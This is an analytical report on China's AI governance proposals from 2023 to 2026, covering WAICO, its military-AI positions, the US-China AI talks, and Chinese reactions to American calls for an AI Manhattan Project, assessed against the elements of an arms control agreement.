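# China's official and scholarly positions on AI arms control and on calls for an American AI Manhattan Project

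## China's official proposals, 2023 to 2026

Arms control means agreed limits between states on developing, holding or using weapons or dangerous technologies. China and the United States lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), but they have no arms control treaty covering it. China's government has nevertheless put proposals in writing: a statement of principles in 2023, an action plan in 2025 and, in 2026, the founding agreement of an international organisation. Over the same period, some Americans have urged their own government to launch an "AI Manhattan Project", named after the programme that built the atomic bomb. It would aim to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before China does. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across all or nearly all mental tasks.

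An American AI Manhattan Project could arguably help arms control, even though it looks like the opposite. If the American and Chinese governments each ran their country's most advanced AI work, they could bargain over it directly, and each would know whose facilities to inspect. Whether China would accept such a bargain depends partly on what it has already proposed.

### Who speaks for China

Only the organs of the state can bind China, but foreign readers often quote a professor's statement about AI as "China", just as they would the president's. A government representative signs a treaty, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for the legislature between its yearly sessions, ratifies it. The committee ratified the treaty for the new AI organisation on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

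Speeches by President Xi Jinping and Premier Li Qiang rank next, along with published ministry documents. They set the line that other officials follow, but they create no legal duty towards another country. State media such as the Xinhua news agency, the broadcaster CGTN and the newspaper Economic Daily repeat and elaborate on that line. Their coverage is a good guide to what Beijing wants to stress, but it cannot commit Beijing to anything.

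University think tanks can speak more freely. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing is the most relevant here, because its scholars regularly meet American experts. Ministries, including the Foreign Ministry, reportedly also commission research from it. Such commissions give scholars readers in government, but do not make their articles policy. In July 2026 Tsinghua CISS (2026) devoted a podcast episode to the new organisation and asked whether China and the United States could engage through it. The Foreign Ministry's account of the signing does not mention that possibility.

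Statements by scientists and their associations carry the least official authority, though their views are sometimes close to the government's. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association, which still faced domestic obstacles and geopolitical tension. In April 2026 sixteen Chinese organisations issued their own governance initiative, according to Digital Watch's *China science groups release global AI governance initiative*. The initiative's themes of shared benefit, security and fairness are close to the government's, but it is hard for outsiders to tell how much of that similarity comes from agreement and how much from prudence.

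### What an arms control agreement has to settle

Anyone drafting an arms control agreement has to decide whom it binds, what it forbids, at what threshold the ban begins, how the parties will check compliance, and what happens after a breach.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which China ratified in 1997, addresses each of these points. It forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and each state must enforce the ban on its own citizens and companies. Since some of the most dangerous chemicals also have medical and research uses, a country may hold up to one tonne of them in total for permitted purposes. An international body in The Hague inspects sites. If a country cheats, the other members can suspend its rights and take the case to the United Nations (UN) Security Council.

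AI makes several of these answers harder to write. A model that finds flaws in software can help defenders or attackers, so a ban on "dangerous AI" needs a threshold, such as a limit on the computing power used in training or a score on a test of some hazardous ability. Without one, each party decides for itself what the ban covers. Verification, or checking that another party is keeping an agreement, is also difficult because developers can copy software in minutes and a data centre running a forbidden training job looks the same from the outside as any other.

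### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. The official English text, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023), has a short preamble and eleven recommendations, nearly all phrased as "we should". It is a unilateral declaration addressed to all other governments and to anyone who builds AI.

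China's recommendation on testing includes the principle of human control, which holds that people must always be able to direct and stop AI. China asks "R&D entities", the companies and institutes that develop AI, to make their systems more explainable, to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", and to build technology that people can review, monitor and trace. China also wants tests that sort AI systems by level of risk, and management suited to each level. The recommendation does not define control, so the phrase would cover a system whose operator approves every action, and perhaps also one that an engineer can switch off but seldom looks at.

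China places the duty on developers, whom governments ordinarily regulate. The Initiative does not cover state-run AI projects, in which the government would be the developer and would therefore both owe the duty and enforce it.

The only sentence on military AI calls for all countries, "especially major countries", to take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to the research, development and application of AI in the military field. This covers laboratory work as well as battlefield use, and "major countries" must include China. But the obligation is only to have an attitude, so no army would have to give up a weapon or programme to comply, and no rival could show that it had not complied.

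China is more definite about equality. The Initiative states that every country, whatever its size, strength or social system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI. An AI treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons and obliges the other members to do without them, would contradict that principle by licensing a few powers and banning everyone else. Equal limits on all countries would be consistent with it. China also calls for making AI technologies available to the public on open-source terms, which is hard to reconcile with limits of any sort because a developer cannot recall the copies of a model it has released.

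The sharpest language concerns trade and alliances. China opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and it opposes disrupting the global supply chain through technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". The text names no country, but the United States had tightened its controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China on 17 October 2023, the day before Xi's announcement, and most readers would have understood the reference. The clause matters for verification because counting chips is one of the more practical ways to monitor large AI projects. Since China objects to "unilateral" measures, its objection covers chip tracking that Washington imposes but arguably not tracking that both governments negotiate.

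China supports "discussions within the United Nations framework" on establishing an international body to govern AI, which stops short of supporting the body itself. It also wants decisions by consensus, a gradual approach and full respect for differences between countries' policies. A consensus rule would protect China, like every other member, from obligations it had not accepted.

### The Global AI Governance Action Plan

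Li Qiang presented the follow-up in July 2025 at China's large annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) has thirteen points, most of them about growth: digital infrastructure, data, energy, AI in industry, open-source communities and technical standards. A milder wish to "reduce and remove technology barriers" replaces the earlier complaints about exclusive groups and coercive measures. The plan also omits the earlier sentence on military AI and the phrase "human control", although "controllability" remains in the preamble.

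Point 10 deals with safety and comes closest to proposing the mechanisms an agreement would need. China proposes timely risk assessments, a system for testing and evaluating AI, tiered management, and a safety framework that countries widely recognise. It wants governments to share information about AI risks and threats and to develop emergency responses. It also proposes more spending on research into how models work, and ways of tracing AI services to prevent misuse.

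Some of this could serve arms control later. If two governments had already agreed on how to test a model for a dangerous ability, they could use that test to set a threshold. If they also regularly reported accidents, each would learn something about the other's laboratories. But point 10 does not specify what a government must report, to whom or how soon, or whether the duty covers models that a developer has built but not released. A country could consider the point fulfilled after announcing a risk framework and publishing a few good practices.

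Point 11 names the UN as the "main channel" for this work. China backs two UN mechanisms, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Global Dialogue is a forum for discussion and cannot impose rules. Another session is due in New York in May 2027, according to a Brookings review of the 2026 summits.

Point 12 proposes mutual recognition of safety assessments as part of capacity building, which means helping developing countries acquire AI skills and equipment. China lists "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment" alongside joint laboratories and training programmes. Under mutual recognition, one country accepts the results of another's tests, as regulators do with car parts or medicines, so exporters do not have to pass the same test twice. Verification, by contrast, is meant for cases where the other side's own report may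 be false. A platform for mutual recognition could still produce common test methods, which inspectors would need, but it would work best between governments that already trust each other.

The thirteen points do not mention arms control or verification between states. China addresses military AI in separate position papers and in talks with Washington, so the omission may reflect this separation more than a change in position. Still, China's most detailed general programme for AI governance is civilian.

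### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in the same Shanghai speech. He warned delegates, many of them from developing countries, about an emerging AI "monopoly", as Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reported. Xi promoted the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea that November, and by June 2026 the government was stepping up preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

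Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with Foreign Minister Wang Yi signing for China. The signatories included Russia and, according to Caixin Global (2026), Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Ethiopia and Cameroon. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Serbia, Belarus and Cuba. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), bringing the total to 37. By November the Foreign Ministry was counting 38 founding members, so either another country had signed or the ministry was including China, which the earlier count had left out.

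China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, headquartered in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. In 2023 China had supported discussions about an AI institution within the UN framework, but the organisation it founded three years later is outside the UN system. UN Secretary-General António Guterres does not appear to have objected. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that he attended the ceremony and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's Initiative.

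The organisation's powers are less clear, because China's published accounts summarise the agreement without reproducing it. The fullest summary is *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, by the Xinhua reporters 孙 and 周 (2026). According to this article, the agreement covers purposes, principles, functions, organisational structure, decision-making and membership. The article gives no detail on the organs, the voting rules or how many countries must ratify the agreement before it enters into force.

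They do describe WAICO's work, which gives priority to building capacity through training, technical cooperation and joint research. WAICO will also match countries that need AI products and services with countries that can supply them, encourage shared open-source development, and support the UN's role and its development goals. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body to which six of the signatories belong, lists harmonising technical standards and making systems interoperable among the main functions, and safe and trustworthy AI as an objective. Neither account lists military AI or any right to inspect a member's laboratories or data centres.

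孙 and 周 report that WAICO is a platform for exchange and cooperation, and that joining it will not place "unnecessary" constraints on any country's AI development. Governments say such things to reassure hesitant members, and the word "unnecessary" leaves room for necessary constraints. Still, an organisation with a mandate to limit dangerous AI would have been hard to promote in those terms.

WAICO has a founding agreement but has barely begun to operate. China was the first country to ratify the agreement, in a one-sentence decision with no reservation or declaration attached, which 北京日报 printed in full in *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the organisation still had to be brought into actual operation and that it would focus on the Global South, as the Xinhua reporters 曹 and 孙 (2026) recorded in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*.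 Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, according to Казаков (2026) in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance after the summer signings, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a report from SESEC, the European standards office in China.

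The United States has not joined WAICO, and these accounts name no other G7 member among the signatories. Washington's objection extends beyond WAICO. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to bring AI under centralised global governance. India also stayed out. Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* interprets this as one of the strategic choices that competition over chips, models and standards forces on governments, but that is not a statement of Indian policy. For arms control, the American absence matters far more than India's, because any limits WAICO's members agreed on could leave the world's leading AI companies unaffected.

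### Influence, markets and the claim to speak for developing countries

Western analysts tend to see these proposals as a bid for influence. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) links the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) to the progress of Chinese models, arguing that as they catch up with American ones, Beijing wants to set the rules for how others use AI. CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) brings together experts to consider whose interests WAICO would serve.

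This assistance may also serve China's commercial interests, since a government that trains another country's engineers, helps write its technical standards and introduces it to suppliers is well placed to sell to it for years. The official documents offer some support for this suspicion. The Action Plan includes "supply-demand matchmaking events for the AI industry", and 孙 and 周 list matchmaking between suppliers and users as one of WAICO's main tasks.

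Beijing replies that someone needed to give developing countries a voice. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the state-run Economic Daily (经济日报), argued that AI governance is fragmented, lags behind the technology and badly under-represents developing countries. Xi called WAICO an answer to the Global South. Guterres made a similar point without referring to China's interests, telling the Shanghai conference that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern the technology. CISS reported a concrete offer of help, 5,000 specialised training places for developing countries.

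The two accounts are compatible, and both are probably true. Governments often pursue influence by supplying something that other governments want. The criticism applies more strongly to WAICO than to the Action Plan, which at least includes testing, information sharing and emergency response. In the published summaries, training and industrial cooperation are near the top of WAICO's tasks. If safety were its main purpose, one would expect to find incident reporting or joint testing of dangerous models there.

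### The five questions and China's three texts

| | Initiative (2023) | Action Plan (2025) | WAICO agreement (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is bound?** | Nobody in law; recommendations to all countries and developers | Nobody in law; a call to all parties | The states that join |
| **What is forbidden?** | Nothing outright; China "opposes" disinformation, interference in other countries and coercive trade measures | Nothing | No ban in the official summaries |
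| **At what threshold?** | Risk tiers, without definitions | Risk tiers, without definitions | None in the official summaries |
| **How do parties check?** | AI that people can review and trace; no checks between states | Testing and mutual recognition; no checks between states | No inspection among the published functions |
| **What follows a breach?** | No provision | No provision | None in the official summaries |

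Only WAICO creates legal obligations, and judging by the summaries, these concern membership in the organisation and don't limit AI. They fall far short of the Chemical Weapons Convention. However, the absence of limits and inspection clauses is weak evidence about what China would accept from Washington in a private negotiation. Governments seldom publish concessions they might make, especially before the other side has offered anything, and a global declaration is an odd place for thresholds that only two or three countries could cross.

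The texts are better evidence of what China would find politically difficult to accept. China has told dozens of governments that every country has an equal right to develop AI and that technology controls by one country against another are illegitimate. If it later signed an agreement that restricted advanced AI to a few countries, those governments could cite these statements against it. An agreement between Chinese and American state-run projects would invite this criticism if it also shut out other countries. The criticism would be much weaker if the agreement limited only China and the United States.

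## Military AI and China's talks with the United States

China submitted its two most detailed papers on military AI to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty under which governments restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The CCW's group of government experts on autonomous weapons works by consensus, so any member can block a result.

### What China has written

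In its *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked all countries, especially major ones, to develop military AI prudently and not to seek "absolute military advantage". Most of its requests concern conduct that each government would police for itself, such as restraint in research, training for operators and clear responsibility for mistakes. The requirement that people be able to suspend a weapon system at any time is more concrete. An inspector could test for a working stop command, unlike prudence, although a software update could remove the command after the inspector had left.

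In July 2022 China (2022) told the expert group which autonomous weapons it considered "unacceptable". Such a weapon has five characteristics:

1. It carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill.
2. No human intervenes in its task or controls it at any point.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
5. It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

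China suggested that countries consider a legal ban on weapons with all five characteristics, modelled on the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers. A weapon that lacked any one of them would fall outside the ban. The ban would therefore not cover a drone that finds and kills people without human approval if its operators could recall it, a missile that nobody can recall but that attacks only tanks, or an unstoppable, indiscriminate lethal weapon whose software never changes after it leaves the factory.

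Probably no army would want a weapon with all five characteristics, since its own troops would be among the targets. The laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate attacks, so the ban would restrict armies very little. China also described the list as "not limited to" these five, which leaves room for further conditions that would make the ban cover even fewer weapons.

"Acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous if they always remain under human control, can be suspended by people at any time and comply with the laws of war. Each country would decide how to regulate them. The tank-hunting missile fits neither of the two categories China proposed.

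In *A humanitarian perspective on military AI*, prepared for a 2023 security forum in Beijing, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) saw parallels between China's position and its own. But the ICRC wants to prohibit any autonomous weapon that either targets people directly or behaves unpredictably, such as one controlled by machine learning.

In a short passage on military AI, the arms control white paper that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted in November 2025 repeats the demand for human control over weapons "to prevent unauthorized actions", a concern that is as much about military command as humanitarian protection. China also declares that it "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race", and in the same sentence says that it is developing AI-enabled forces in line with global military trends and its own defence needs. The two statements are consistent if an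 arms race means building weapons only to outdo a rival, but a rival would have trouble telling from outside whether China was doing that.

In the passage on military AI, China asks only for a governance framework "based on broad consensus". It does not mention the 2022 categories or call for a ban. But in the chapter on outer space, it asks for a legally binding treaty and points to the draft it wrote with Russia.

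The same white paper contains some of the best evidence that China can accept inspections. By the end of 2024, China had received 701 on-site inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, more than any other member, including 508 at civilian industrial plants. It accepted them under a treaty that applies the same rules to every member and covers a weapon most armies have given up. China has much more reason to keep inspectors out of its AI laboratories, but it cannot easily object to inspection in principle.

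### Votes and declarations

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *killer robots un vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). China abstained. It abstained again in December 2024, when the vote was 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Resolution 79/L.77 adopted by the General Assembly on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

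Neither resolution would have required China to give up a weapon. The second merely arranged informal consultations in New York, and Human Rights Watch blamed the lack of a mandate for treaty negotiations on a small number of states, "notably the United States". China's reluctance probably has more to do with the forum. The General Assembly decides by majority, whereas China can block any proposal in the CCW's expert group, and in its 2022 paper it insisted that talks on its two categories stay within that group's mandate. In November 2025, a General Assembly committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a third resolution, which urged the CCW to finish the elements of a possible agreement. The tally in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) does not show how China voted.

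On the same day, the committee approved two resolutions on military AI more broadly, according to Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). One encouraged states to address the risks and arranged a three-day meeting. Five countries voted against it, including the United States and Russia but not China. The other called on nuclear-armed states to ensure that humans, not machines, have ultimate control over the use of nuclear weapons. In the full General Assembly, every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), an analysis from RSIS, a Singapore research school. China therefore did not vote for a principle that Xi had affirmed with an American president a year earlier.

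China has also become less willing to sign the non-binding declarations from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Netherlands and South Korea started. According to RSIS, China and the United States both endorsed the first declaration, in The Hague in 2023. Only the United States endorsed the second, in Seoul in 2024, and neither endorsed the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. By the end of that month, 40 of the 85 countries that attended the Spanish summit had signed.

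China's delegate in Spain, Li Chijiang of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, called for prudence, human control and support for the UN. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports a franker explanation of why China did not sign, from the Beijing Daily reporter Jin Liang. Jin objected that phrases such as "responsible use" are vague and that the declaration did nothing to offset the advantage of countries that started early. Jin wrote that China was catching up quickly in military AI and needed to preserve its freedom to develop and deploy it. Jin also thought secrecy would make any rules very hard to verify.

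This is a journalist's account and does not commit the ministry to a position. The complaint about vagueness is odd because China's own papers use vague words such as "prudent" and "responsible". The argument about catching up is more persuasive, and it would apply more strongly to a binding treaty than to a declaration.

### From Geneva to Washington

President Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to open government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on Chinese technology. The meeting produced no joint statement, and no second round followed while Biden was in office.

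Biden and Xi themselves achieved more when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. It is still the most definite thing China and the United States have jointly said about AI and weapons.

President Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The two sides adopted the phrase "a constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability". A centre at Fudan University (2026) argued that the meeting had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks. The visit led to few major new deals of any kind, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026). Reports of a planned AI dialogue followed in July. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators took this as a sign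 that Washington feared China was pulling ahead.

That dialogue took place in the United States in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations. China's Commerce Ministry called it the first on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats and security officials had run the Geneva talks. At the September talks, economic officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The arrangement includes AI in negotiations that both leaders follow closely, but it also leaves the subject to trade negotiators, who have no authority over the military, and ties it to a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027.

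Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later produced commitments to a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted both governments' texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would take place "by" November 2026. China's State Council called it an "AI Dialogue" and said the next exchange would be "in" November. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text used only "AI". The governments separately agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

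In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such exchanges would be useful groundwork for an agreement, because two governments that test models in the same way could discuss the same results, even if they disagreed about them.

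Neither government appears to have confirmed that the November round took place or reported any results. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), an online discussion scheduled for 23 November, treated the next steps as an open question. Officials may have met privately, counted their discussions around the Shenzhen summit as the round, or postponed it.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

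Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", and he counted this among the main achievements of the trip (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

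In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account does not mention military operations.

| | Bessent's account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Status** | An agreement between two leaders | Xi's view of what both countries should do |
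| **Subject** | Military decisions and operations | AI in general |
| **Scope** | "Any" military decision at one point, "major" operations at others | Always |
| **Human role** | Involvement | Control |

The accounts do not contradict each other. China has asked for human control of weapons since 2021, so Xi could have agreed to Bessent's version without changing policy. But Xinhua reported an agreement on an action plan for the relationship and did not describe the exchange on AI as an agreement. The Foreign Ministry's account also described no agreed safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

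Perhaps Trump and Xi each said that humans should stay in charge, and Bessent presented the overlap as a deal. It is also possible that China accepted something in private that it did not want to publish. After Lima, both governments published the same commitment. Until Beijing confirms the Shenzhen commitment, it is safer to treat it as an American official's description of a conversation.

Even as Bessent described it, the commitment would be loose. He did not define a major operation, and a strike on a single vehicle might not count as one. A human could be "involved" by spending a few seconds approving each target on a list that a machine had chosen.

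Trump also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but acknowledged that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. This position rules out the kind of UN-centred framework that China says it prefers. It still allows an agreement between the two governments, whose talks have so far been bilateral.

### Chip controls in the same week

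Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. Bessent said the most advanced chip China could still buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200.

He justified the controls by arguing that America's technological lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks. He also argued that competition would not affect the understanding on military decisions. This is plausible, since two armies can keep humans in charge however many chips each owns. But it would not hold for an agreement that limited how powerful an AI system either side could train, because a system's power depends largely on the chips used to train it.

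China's case builds on the equal right to AI that it asserted in its 2023 Initiative. In the white paper, it objects to stretching the idea of national security and opposes export controls "as a tool for decoupling". It also describes its own export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, so it objects to the purpose of the American controls rather than to export controls in general. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators add that further curbs will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. Bessent partly supported this view, noting that China had ordered few H200s while it built up its own chip industry, although he thought it was "probably many years behind".

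The chip controls complicate an agreement. Chinese negotiators will suspect that an American proposal to cap computing power is an attempt to make China's disadvantage permanent. American negotiators will hesitate to relax the controls first, because there is not yet a way to check what China would do with the chips. And as China replaces Nvidia's products with its own, American sales records will cover less of the computing power that inspectors would need to count.

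### What the two governments have actually agreed

Both governments have published the 2024 nuclear statement and the two commitments of September 2026 (the dialogue and the incident channel). The dialogue obliges them only to exchange views. The nuclear statement and the channel are more specific, but neither comes close to covering all five questions that an arms control agreement has to settle.

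| | Nuclear statement (2024) | Incident channel (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Who is bound?** | Both governments, politically but not in law | Both governments, politically but not in law |
| **What is forbidden?** | By implication, leaving the decision to use nuclear weapons to a machine | Nothing |
| **At what threshold?** | The decision itself; AI may still help with warning, targeting and communications | "AI incidents", with no published definition |
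| **How do parties check?** | No provision | No provision; each relies on what the other reports |
| **What follows a breach?** | No provision | No provision |

The nuclear statement only partly supports the idea that state control makes agreements easier. Both states already fully control their nuclear weapons, which probably helped Biden and Xi cover them in a single sentence but did not make the promise easier to verify. To check it, each side would have to open its nuclear command systems to the other, and few secrets matter more to either. A state-run AI project with military aims might be just as closed.

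State control of AI development could both help and hinder the incident channel. America's leading AI developers are private companies, so Washington can pass on only what they report or what it discovers itself. Washington would learn sooner of an incident at a government laboratory, but officials would have stronger reasons to keep it from Beijing.

### What China's conduct adds to its papers

In its papers, China addresses all countries and calls for the UN to take a central role. But it made its most specific commitment on AI and weapons in a meeting with an American president, and it would not vote for the same principle at the UN. China may have disliked other parts of the UN resolution, but the pattern suggests that it is more willing to accept limits agreed with the United States as an equal than limits set by a majority of states.

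China has also kept talking under pressure. It suspended nuclear arms control talks with Washington in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan, but in November 2026, days after the new chip controls, Xi met Trump and asked for closer coordination on AI safety. Talks that have not yet required a concession are easy to continue, so this is only modest evidence of what China would give up.

There is no record of China refusing AI inspections, but neither China nor the United States appears to have publicly proposed any. China has admitted inspectors to chemical plants hundreds of times, but its willingness to admit them to data centres and AI laboratories therefore remains untested.

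## Chinese responses to calls for an American AI Manhattan Project

On 19 November 2024, three days after Biden and Xi met in Lima, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), an official American advisory body, urged Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI. This was the first of 32 recommendations in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). All twelve commissioners voted for the report, though Congress does not have to follow their advice.

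### What Americans proposed

The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains, which "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* pointed out that the two parts of this definition conflict, because a system that equals humans does not surpass the best of them. The definition would also work poorly as a treaty threshold, since two governments could disagree for years about whether either had crossed it.

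The USCC wanted Congress to authorise and fund multiyear executive-branch contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in a system that moves government orders to the front of a supplier's queue. But the commission gave no specific investment strategies, Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*.

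Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea to the others, defended it a few months later in an interview with Axios. He argued that the United States had to be the "first mover" and that the programme would have to consist of contracts with AI companies. Asked whether humans might lose control of AGI, he acknowledged risks and said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese, but he did not explain how anyone would control it.

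Because the USCC's plan relies on contracts, it would not necessarily produce the kind of state-run project that could simplify arms control negotiations. Companies could keep their own models and data centres, and Washington would control only what the contracts gave it. Contractors also did much of the work in the original Manhattan Project, but the US Army ran the programme and the government owned the bomb.

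A year later Trump launched the Genesis Mission. His order, published as the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), describes America as being in a race for dominance in AI and calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". But the Genesis Mission is not a race to AGI, a term that appears nowhere in the order. Trump told the Energy Department to combine government supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one platform, and to apply it to at least 20 problems in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. The department hopes to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

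The comparison between the Genesis Mission and the Manhattan Project is partly rhetorical. The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) names the Apollo programme as the inspiration. *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025) notes that an executive order cannot itself provide new funding or legal authority. However, the Energy Department also looks after America's nuclear warheads, and the mission's first public challenges include nuclear weapons work, according to Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. A Chinese military planner would have some reason to doubt that the mission was only a science programme.

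### The official response and state media

China's government does not appear to have answered the USCC's proposal publicly. No journalist asked about the commission's report at the Foreign Ministry's press conference the day after it was published, according to the ministry's transcript (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 20, 2024*, 2024). The closest thing to an answer came in June 2026, when a journalist asked about Western claims of a US-China race. The spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that AI should not become a domain of confrontation among major powers (Zhao, *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation*, 2026). A ministry has little reason to respond to advice that Congress has not adopted, so its silence is not evidence of how Beijing would treat a real programme.

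Xu and Yang (2024) mentioned the AI recommendation in *US report on China slammed*, an article for the state-run China Daily, but gave more space to trade. They quoted an American professor, Anthony Moretti, who warned that treating everything as a threat leaves no room for cooperation. The Chinese scholar they interviewed discussed only the USCC's proposal to revoke China's normal trade status.

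On 30 December, Global Times published a fuller reply, *US Manhattan Project-style AI plan exposes its urge to maintain tech dominance* (2024), by an unnamed expert at the China Center for Information Industry Development, a research institute under the industry ministry. Despite the hostile headline, much of the article discusses what other countries could learn from the plan. The expert attributed the original Manhattan Project's success largely to its ability to mobilise top scientists, engineers and technology, and concluded that a government facing a major technological challenge needs to "coordinate human, material, and financial resources".

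This echoes an old Communist Party slogan about concentrating strength to accomplish big things. The expert did not propose talks or limits on AGI, or discuss the danger of losing control of it. One article by one analyst is weak evidence of what the government would do, but it shows that a reader close to the state could see the American plan as a reason for a larger Chinese effort.

### What Chinese scholars have written

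Some Chinese scholars refer to the Manhattan Project by name, but in discussing the Genesis Mission. Xin, Yao and colleagues at Fudan University, in *National Mobilization for the AI Era* (2026), called the mission "a nationwide mobilization comparable to the Apollo Program and the Manhattan Project" and expect it to reshape technological competition. Another Fudan analysis presents the order launching the mission as part of a shift in 2025 towards a government "actively guiding industrial resources". These scholars attach more weight to the order than its legal force alone would justify. Scholars who see a science platform as national mobilisation would probably find an openly declared AGI programme more alarming.

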